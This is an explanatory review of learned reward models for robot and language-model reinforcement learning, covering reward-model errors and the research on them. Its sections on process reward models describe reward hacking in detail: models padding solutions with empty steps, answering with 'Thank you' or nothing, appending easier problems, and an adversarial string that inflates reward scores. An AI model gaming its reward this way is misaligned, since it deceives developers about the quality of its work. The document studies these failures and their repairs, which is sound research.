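Many studies train the policy and the reward model together and report only how well that policy does. McKinney and colleagues call this policy the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the data for the reward model. To test the reward model itself, they freeze it and use it to train a new policy, which they call a relearner, from scratch.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. In each cycle, the sampler trains, and then the reward model learns from comparisons of the sampler's clips under the true reward. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they fitted ten reward models and trained five relearners on each model.

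Samplers with more practice earned higher true returns, but relearners trained on their reward models did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data explains this. A sampler with 1 million steps improves slowly, so its clips cover the whole range from bad running to good. One with 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. Its reward model is then fitted to few examples of the transition from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn first.

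The true reward in HalfCheetah is roughly a weighted sum of the model's inputs, so a network should be able to represent it easily. Poor data is therefore a more plausible explanation than an overly complex reward. However, the researchers did not vary the range of the clips separately from the amount of training the sampler had received, and more training did not significantly increase failures in their small grid tasks.

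One of these smaller tasks shows how gaps in the data do harm. A doorway connects two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers usually stay there, so the reward model gets little data about the outer room and can make almost any prediction for it. If it predicts a higher reward for some cell in the outer room than for staying in the inner room, a new policy trained on the reward model will go to that cell.

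Some relearners trained on a single network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the data, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves did about equally well with one network or five, so measuring only the samplers would not have shown the improvement.

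As in best-of-n sampling, averaging independent errors lowers the largest overestimate. Suppose the correct prediction for staying inside is 1.5, and the predictions for 50 cells outside are independent normal draws with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 50 is about 2.2 on average, which is enough to draw the agent outside. Averaging the predictions of five independent networks lowers the highest to about 1.0, so the agent stays inside.

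McKinney and colleagues caution that training the sampler less or averaging several networks may not help in larger tasks. A developer who needs only one policy can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. Relearning matters when developers want to reuse a reward model with a new policy, a better algorithm or a different robot.

### Rewards for following instructions

Vision-language models are attractive mainly because they can be reused. They process images and text together and can in principle reward any task that a sentence can describe. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this idea in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. Their reward models convert an instruction and the agent's recent behaviour into two vectors, or lists of numbers. The reward rises with the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

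The researchers fine-tuned these models on expert recordings, which they labelled using the games' internal data. They then added the similarity reward to the game's own sparse reward. The exact reward therefore remained available throughout, but the model predicted whether the agent was following instructions, not that reward.

There were three environments: the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, a grid world where the agent has to find its way to objects in a long sequence. For comparison, the researchers used a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for unfamiliar observations and contains no information about the task. One similarity model, Pixl2R, used only the current frame, while the other, ELLM-, used changes over time:

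| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM-, corrected | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, corrected, with novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, corrected, with novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

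Before correction, agents trained with either similarity reward did worse than agents with no added reward, though the difference was very small for ELLM- in Montezuma's Revenge. The models gave high scores to recordings played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added, and to recordings that showed only half of a two-part instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs.

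Huang and colleagues suspected that these false positives did more harm than false negatives, where the model fails to reward correct behaviour. They tested this with an artificial reward model that was given the correct subgoals. One version did not reward x per cent of them. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at other locations covering x per cent of the map. The false positives reduced the final score more.

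However, the two versions contain different amounts of error. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 each, and x is 10. The first version removes one subgoal, or 1 unit of reward, while the second adds 0.1 at 100 locations, or 10 units. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, but it can't show that a false positive is worse than a false negative of the same size. The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that a false positive acts like an overestimate in a heuristic, which removes the protection that pessimism provides.

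Their correction, BiMI, first replaces the similarity score with a yes-or-no verdict. The threshold is high, but low enough that a chosen share of correct recordings, such as 90 per cent, still pass. The agent can collect the reward only once per instruction, which rules out loops. BiMI then reduces the reward for instructions that pass too often:

reward = max(verdict − f, 0)

Here f is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model accepted the instruction. If the model accepted "climb the ladder" at 30 per cent of steps, the reward for that instruction falls from 1 to 0.7.

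The correction greatly improved scores in Minigrid, slightly improved them in Montezuma's Revenge and reduced them in Crafter. Combining it with the novelty bonus gave the best results in Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin. In Minigrid, the combination was hardly better than the novelty bonus alone, and in Crafter it still scored well below training with no added reward. BiMI therefore removed much of the harm from the similarity rewards, but these rewards clearly helped in only one of the three environments.

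These results apply to image-and-text models from 2021 and 2022, which handle negation and the order of events poorly. Newer robot reward models build on much larger vision-language models.

### Robot rewards with a simulator as judge

*RoboReward* (January 2026) includes a test of fitting a known reward on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. The researchers labelled recorded episodes with the simulator's exact reward and trained a vision-language model to predict the labels from video. The model gave each episode a single score, which they used to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations.

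Policies trained on predicted progress scores, either continuous or with five levels, did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's exact success-or-failure score. Policies trained on a predicted success-or-failure score did significantly worse. A likely reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success changes a five-level score only from 4 to 5, but changes a success-or-failure score from 0 to 1. The results are averages over three runs.

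The researchers also trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy, including the original vision-language model and versions saved at different stages of fitting. The models' accuracy on held-out episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' performance. This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues, whose accurate models trained useless policies, but those policies started from scratch and drifted into behaviour such as spinning. The Robomimic policies started from demonstrations, so their episodes probably looked more like the held-out ones. The correlation also partly reflects the obvious difference between unfinished and finished reward models.

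Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained robot policies on predicted rewards inside a video model that predicted the results of the robot's actions. They tested the policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the simulator can check success exactly. In one comparison, all methods started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task and could use 2,500 simulator episodes for each group of tasks. The starting policy succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning directly on those episodes raised this to 44.6 per cent, while using them to train the video model and then training the policy inside it raised it to 69.5 per cent.

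Jiang and colleagues compared two learned rewards for the imagined episodes. The sparse one was a small image classifier that classified each predicted frame as a success or not. The dense one was a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters that took four consecutive frames as input and scored progress from 0 to 10. Its training labels came from the known outcomes of earlier episodes: 0 for every frame of a failed episode, 10 for success, and 1 to 9 for the frames leading up to a success, depending on how close they were to it.

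The dense reward led to faster learning at first, but both rewards led to similar final performance. The dense reward also made the imagined practice about three times slower, because the vision-language model takes much more computation. Its early advantage may therefore disappear when measured in hours instead of training steps. Jiang and colleagues used the sparse reward in all their main experiments.

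The starting policy may explain why dense rewards made so little difference. It already succeeded 13.8 to 63.6 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks, so even a success-or-failure reward gave it useful feedback fairly often. A robot that almost never succeeded would probably benefit more from dense rewards. Both rewards were learned, so the comparison does not show how the exact reward would have performed. The results are available only as learning curves.

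Learned success signals became less reliable as the policy changed. During training, the success rate in episodes generated by the video model kept rising while the real one lagged behind, partly because the video model sometimes showed a successful grasp where the real robot would have missed. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected new episodes with the improved policy and updated the video model. On two groups of tasks, policies trained with 1,500 episodes from the starting policy succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 episodes from the same policy raised this only to 77.5 per cent, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 per cent.

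They also started some imagined episodes shortly before the point where the policy tended to fail, which gave errors less time to build up. Without this step, the success rate fell from 82.5 to 79.7 per cent.

### Robot rewards without an exact reward

For real robots, researchers usually have to make the training labels in other ways. They often take a successful demonstration and assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1, so frame t of a video with T frames gets the label t/T. These labels keep rising even when the robot pauses.

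A model trained only on successful videos may also give high scores to failures. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards, so that a robot that has picked up a cup appears to drop it. If a ten-frame video plays forwards to frame 6 and then backwards for three frames, the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The model also learns to predict zero progress when the video and instruction don't match.

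ReWiND avoids a shortcut similar to Seaquest's score display. If the network knew the position of every frame in the video, it could predict progress by counting frames, so the researchers mark only the first frame's position. The policy's reward is the predicted progress at each step plus a bonus for success. In the experiments, a person confirms success. The bonus has to be large enough to make finishing worth more than waiting. If success ends the episode and 100 steps are left, a robot that waits at 90 per cent progress earns 90 before discounting, while one that finishes immediately earns only 1 plus the bonus.

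Recordings of real failures are plentiful, but it is hard to label how much progress each frame represents. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole videos. Its model learns to estimate progress using successful demonstrations. It also learns to rank a successful video above a failed one with the same instruction, which doesn't require progress labels for the failed video. The model receives eight frames from each video, so it can't use length as a sign of quality. The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

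*RoboReward* creates examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create partial successes. They tested both additions on videos with scores from 1 to 5, which people had checked. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was off by 0.845 points on average. Training without the shortened videos raised the error to 1.075, and training without either kind of artificial example raised it to 1.450. On videos from one robot platform that already had many real failures in the training data, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases.

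Each of these projects reports better robot policies. Zhang and colleagues report that ReWiND did twice as well as competing methods in simulation and improved the policies of a real two-armed robot fivefold. Liang and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each of their policy-learning applications. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two new models from July and August 2026, *VLM-AR3L* and *Dream2Reward*. But comparing reward models doesn't show how much performance a policy loses because of errors in its reward.

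*RoboReward* comes closer to measuring this loss, because its researchers also trained policies on rewards from a person who watched every episode. Neither of the two tasks was in the reward model's training data. These are success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
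| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained to reason about robots. Its average error on the human-checked videos was 0.906 points, compared with 0.665 for RoboReward 8B, so the more accurate model also trained the better policies. Training with RoboReward 8B clearly improved on the starting policy in both tasks. It is less certain that RoboReward 8B is worse than the human, because 50 and 75 per cent are only 10 and 15 successes out of 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

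## Experiments with step rewards in language-model reasoning

Mathematics problems avoid the main difficulty with real robots, because a program can compare a final answer with the answer key at almost no cost. Researchers can therefore follow the true reward throughout training, and can keep it in the training signal alongside a fitted model. A process reward model adds a score for each step to the checker's single verdict. In the simplest arrangement, the language model trains on

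reward = w_v × verdict + w_s × (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The verdict is 1 or 0, the scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and w_v and w_s are weights.

### What an extra step earns

The effect of the step scores depends heavily on how developers combine them. Here are five possible solutions to one problem, with three ways of turning their step scores into a single number:

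| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | Four at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct, with padding | Four at 0.9, ten at 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Wrong and concise | Three at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, with the good steps split up | Twelve at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 11.0 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One empty sentence | One at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

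Summing the step scores rewards every step with a positive score, however low. If w_v is 5 and w_s is 1, the concise correct solution gets a reward of 3.6 + 5 = 8.6, but the wrong solution with 13 steps gets 11.0. The checker judged both correctly, but its reward was too small to offset the difference in summed step scores. This is the same problem as the corridor loop, with sentences in place of moves.

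If the reward is the average of the step scores, an extra step raises it only if that step scores above the average so far. Padding with mediocre steps no longer helps, but splitting good steps into smaller ones still makes a mistake count for less. If the reward is the minimum step score, adding a step can't raise it, but leaving steps out can. The empty sentence ranks first under both the average and the minimum.

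Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the gold-model experiments, tested the sum with these weights in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and fitted the process reward model to labels from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd. The untrained model solved 24.9 per cent of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on the checker's verdict alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When the researchers added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems.

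The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing. In one solution, steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" scored above 0.9, and later one-word steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution earned about 146 points, compared with 5 for a correct answer. Later in training, some steps consisted of a single emoji. The problem comes mostly from adding up the scores, many of which are defensible individually because a step that announces a plan contains no error.

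Summing also gives credit to the wrong steps. A standard policy gradient credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a real nine-step solution that opened with three steps of general thinking and then went wrong. The thinking steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The six calculation steps all received negative credit. One of them was sound and scored 0.90, but the bad steps after it made its total negative. Training on such credits makes the model more likely to write general thinking and less likely to calculate.

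### Putting a limit on the total

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped score = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, the five solutions in the table get totals of 0, −3.0, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. Padding now lowers the total, and splitting doesn't raise it. Adding 5 for a correct answer puts the concise correct solution clearly first. But the empty sentence still scores higher than an honest attempt that fails, so a model gets slightly more reward by not trying a problem it can't solve.

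The Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the reward model because the checker's verdict covers it. With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, as they would for a solution of any length. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.7, the second step's score. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score and the final verdict, and with nothing from the scores of later steps.

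This resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the later value from the earlier one instead of the reverse. The reward for a step depends on a later step that the model hasn't written yet, so the theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

These are the results for the small model on MATH. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, while sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities:

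| Reward used in training | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Verdict | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Verdict and a model that predicts the verdict | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Verdict and raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Verdict and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Verdict and clipped scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
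| Verdict and differenced scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Verdict, with scores clipped and then differenced | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but they improved on training with the verdict alone by only about one point, which could be chance. Gao and colleagues also tested the combined rule on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It did better than the verdict alone on every measure except the greedy accuracy of one model, and that consistency is better evidence for the rule than any single gain. Adding a reward model that predicts the verdict made no difference, presumably because training already used the verdict itself.

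Two simpler remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the reward by length, looked weaker. When the researchers inserted repeated or meaningless steps into correct solutions, some of the padded versions still scored higher than the originals under either remedy.

Cheng and colleagues use the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and every later step gets zero. Suppose a reward model that can give negative scores rates four steps like this:

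| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit, because step 4 makes up for it. Under the minimum, the steps that led to the mistake share the blame. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers multiply each score r_i by a weight and then add up the results as before:

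weight of step i = e^(−r_i/T) / Σⱼ e^(−r_j/T)

When T is small, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the four scores above become approximately 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.

Researchers trained language models from the Qwen2.5 family with a process reward model fitted to human labels. When they used the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by step 80. When they used the minimum instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30 per cent of the steps.

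### Short, padded and empty solutions

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually developed a new exploit, which appeared at training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail. It began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scores a polite sentence as a harmless start even when no solution follows.

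Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw almost the same thing with a different reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, again using the minimum step score as the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American math competition, without a checker. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. By then, the model's output was a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

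Their second reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. To find out what had raised the reward, the researchers had another language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain from training (43 per cent) depended on the wording. Accuracy was too low for the rest to have come mostly from better mathematics.

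These runs were a harsh test because the policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have improved somewhat before the exploits took over, as happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the reward models directly, by searching for a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The string they found raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on new problems. The attack failed against the Qwen model, whose scores fell. Yet it was the Qwen model that gave a perfect reward to a policy with zero accuracy after ordinary training. The attack could only add text to existing solutions, which rarely helps when the score is the minimum over steps, whereas the policy could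 leave the solution out. A reward model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to train on.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, met padding and shortening in the same project. Their reward model is itself a language model. It writes a short explanation for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards mixed the verdict with the share of correct steps:

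reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

The policy responded by splitting simple arithmetic into smaller and smaller steps. A problem that took 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 at training step 270. If one step is wrong, this increase raises the second term only from 0.379 to 0.390. But the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of answers, so when every answer in a group gets the same verdict, that difference of 0.011 can become the whole training signal.

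Another reward, borrowed from earlier work, gave each correct step 1 divided by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned the same total as one. However, the method also subtracts the average step reward from every step, which favors solutions with fewer steps. If that average is 0.15, ten correct steps earn 10 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.5, while a single correct step earns 0.85. The policy learned to put whole solutions into one step. Cheng and colleagues also got solutions with one very long step when they subtracted an average from each step. They fixed this bias by computing the average over tokens and dividing by the maximum length allowed, which is the same for all solutions.

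The crudest exploit, which did not require changing the number of steps, appeared when Rahman and colleagues left the format unrestricted. The policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could already solve, and the reward model gave full marks based on the appended problem. With two versions of the reward model, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero. Requiring exactly one final answer, with no text after it, stopped the exploit.

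### How much the checker decides

No run described so far that summed raw positive scores ended well, whether or not a checker was present. Limiting the total seems to be necessary, but the minimum still led to empty answers when nothing else constrained the policy. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried adding a few checked answers. They had about 8,000 training problems and gave the checker the answers to 800. The figures are average accuracies on five benchmarks, with the minimum wherever step scores were used:

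| Starting model | Before training | Checked answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, 10% of answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination scored highest for all three models, and the answer-checked problems also kept training stable. The largest gain was five points over checked answers, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points come from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. The other two models gained less, 3.8 and 2.7 points, but their gains don't depend on AMC23 in this way. The researchers also report the best version saved during each run, so a run that later collapsed is still scored at its peak. Picking that version requires checked answers, even for the runs that trained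 without them.

Training on the sum of step rewards collapsed at training step 25 with or without the same 800 answers. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, raw step scores ruined the model even though the checker had the answer to every problem. Having correct answers is therefore not enough if a wrong solution can still earn more reward than a correct one.

Weights alone can't ensure this under GRPO. Suppose the checker rejects all eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts whose worst step scores 0.3, and the eighth is an empty sentence with a score of 1.0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the empty sentence has an advantage of 2.65, whether the step scores have a weight of 1 or 0.01. The only correct answer in a group of eight would get the same advantage from the checker alone.

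Cheng and colleagues mostly used a different algorithm, RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the spread of the rewards. Under RLOO with a weight of 0.01, the empty sentence would have an advantage of 0.007, compared with 1 for a lone correct answer. They preferred RLOO for its performance, speed and stability, and did not test this explanation.

A gate on the checker's verdict would protect the policy in both cases:

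reward = verdict × (1 + 0.2 × lowest step score)

The five solutions in the first table would earn 1.18, 1.10, 0, 0 and 0, so padding slightly lowers the reward and wrong or empty answers earn nothing. As in the corridor, a gate needs a limit on the total and doesn't help before the first success. It helps on easy problems, where the checker accepts every answer and only the step scores distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones.

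Rahman and colleagues tested a related gate called Selective Advantage, which uses the reward model's verdict instead of a checker's. If an answer scores above its group's average, only the steps marked correct become more probable. If it scores below, only the steps marked incorrect become less probable. This method averaged 44.0 per cent on three benchmarks, against 41.1 per cent when every step shared the credit for the verdict. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew so long that the reward model found few of their errors, and the gate stopped filtering steps.

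Their main result used no step scores directly and no checked answers at all. The reward was the model's final verdict, after it had explained its judgement of each step, provided the solution had the required format:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.5% |
| Checked answers | 43.9% |
| Verdict after marking each step | 44.1% |
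| Verdict after explaining and marking each step | 47.4% |

Some of these benchmarks are so small that one problem changes the score by over three points. But the advantage over checked answers was still about 3.7 points when Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem. One likely reason for the advantage is that a checker accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Another is that the reward carried knowledge the policy lacked, since the policy had 7 billion parameters, while the reward model had 14 billion and learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model.

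Checking answers doesn't prevent every failure either. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the 10 per cent of checked answers. Training went well until step 361, when the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker tests only the answer, so it accepted them. Within five updates, both reward and accuracy collapsed. Withholding reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

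### Paying for progress and refitting the scores

The reward model can also pay for changes in the chance of success, as Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.30 at the start and then changes like this:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up an equation | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Restates the equation | 0.50 | 0 |
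| Makes a mistake | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Corrects the mistake and simplifies | 0.60 | +0.50 |

Summing the chances would add 0.50 to the total for restating the equation, whereas rewarding progress adds nothing. As in RUDDER, the progress rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, here 0.30, so the policy cannot raise the total indefinitely by repeating itself or by repeatedly making and correcting mistakes. It can still gain by ending with a step that the reward model overrates. If developers set the last chance to zero and let the checker supply the final reward, the step rewards become potential-based shaping, and such overrating no longer changes which solution is best.

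As with Math-Shepherd's labels, these chances depend on which model finishes the solution. If they are the exact chances for the policy in training, progress is the advantage of each step, and the reward saves only the work of estimating it from many samples. Chances measured with a different solver can add information about which partial solutions are worth learning to finish, but they can also mislead if that solver can repair mistakes that the policy can't.

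None of these methods updates the reward model as the policy changes. Cui and colleagues' PRIME (2025) does, and it needs no step labels. It trains a second language model on the checker's verdicts and derives the reward for each token from a ratio of probabilities:

reward for a token = β × ln(probability under the second model / probability under a fixed reference model)

With β = 1, a token gets a reward of 0.41 if the second model gives it a probability of 0.6 and the reference model 0.4, and −0.69 if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The token rewards in a solution add up to β times the logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole text. Developers can therefore train the second model so that this sum is high for solutions the checker accepts and low for the rest, which produces the token rewards with no extra work. The checker has to judge new solutions during training, so each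 batch can also update the reward.

Other teams' comparisons show no clear advantage for PRIME. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 48.9 per cent for the PRIME model and 48.3 for their own model trained on checked answers alone. Rahman and colleagues report 43.6 and 43.9 on a different set of benchmarks. The models come from separate projects with different training recipes, so these figures don't measure the effect of the token rewards alone.

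RL Tango, by Zha and colleagues (2025), also trains its reward model and policy together, with checked answers as the labels. On the five benchmarks that Rahman and colleagues list for it, its scores average 49.5 per cent, compared with 45.2 for their training on checked answers and 48.9 for their best reward model. When Rahman and colleagues used Tango's step reward with a fixed reward model and no penalty on step count, it led to one-step solutions. This fits the idea that refitting removes loopholes as they appear. But Tango's scores come from its own paper, and no experiment here changes only whether the reward model is refitted, so the case for refitting is weaker than the case for limiting the total.

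Some developers have decided that step scores aren't worth the trouble. The DeepSeek-R1 paper, which describes an influential reasoning model trained largely on checked rewards, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several practical obstacles. Steps are hard to define consistently across different styles of writing, and labeling them is expensive. Step scores are also noisier than a verdict on the answer, which leaves more room for reward hacking. The survey concludes that step scores are often the better choice for selecting among finished solutions, but that outcome rewards can do better in reinforcement learning.

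### An accurate reward for one problem

The strongest case for dense rewards comes from an experiment that used a hand-built reward, which avoided fitting errors. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many integer solutions an equation has within certain limits. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as finding the right relations between x and y. The milestones earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25.

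The correct answer earned 1, whatever the judge decided about the milestones. All five milestones together earned 0.6. The answer 118, which comes from counting the same solution twice, also earned 0.6. Attempts that kept returning to the same steps lost 0.3. Later milestones were worth more so that the model would not stop at the early ones.

The researchers also prepared two altered versions of the model before reinforcement learning, one trained to produce the solution and one trained to avoid it. They measured how often each version solved the problem in 128 attempts:

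| Training | Trained to solve it first | Unaltered | Trained to avoid it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The dense reward had little effect on the version of the model that researchers had taught a solution, which already solved the problem fairly often. It had a very large effect on the unaltered model, which rarely solved the problem. The unaltered model combined partial approaches into valid solutions that differed from the one taught to the first version.

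The third version never found the answer, although its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the most partial credit a wrong answer can earn. Because a correct answer earned more than that, training on partial credit did not lower the model's true reward, which had been zero throughout.

Clay and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simpler task. They rewarded Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, for producing a particular film quotation, which it did 0.5 per cent of the time before training. A sparse reward raised this to 10.0 per cent, and a dense reward, given for getting closer to the exact wording, raised it to 48.8 per cent. A larger model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts failed to learn it with either reward. In a version trained on the quotation beforehand, the dense reward did worse than the sparse one, probably because near misses already earned almost the full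 reward.

Clay and colleagues describe their setup as idealised. They knew the problem's solution and its most tempting wrong answer in advance, and they tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. A fitted process reward model, by contrast, has to recognise progress on thousands of problems that nobody has broken into milestones.
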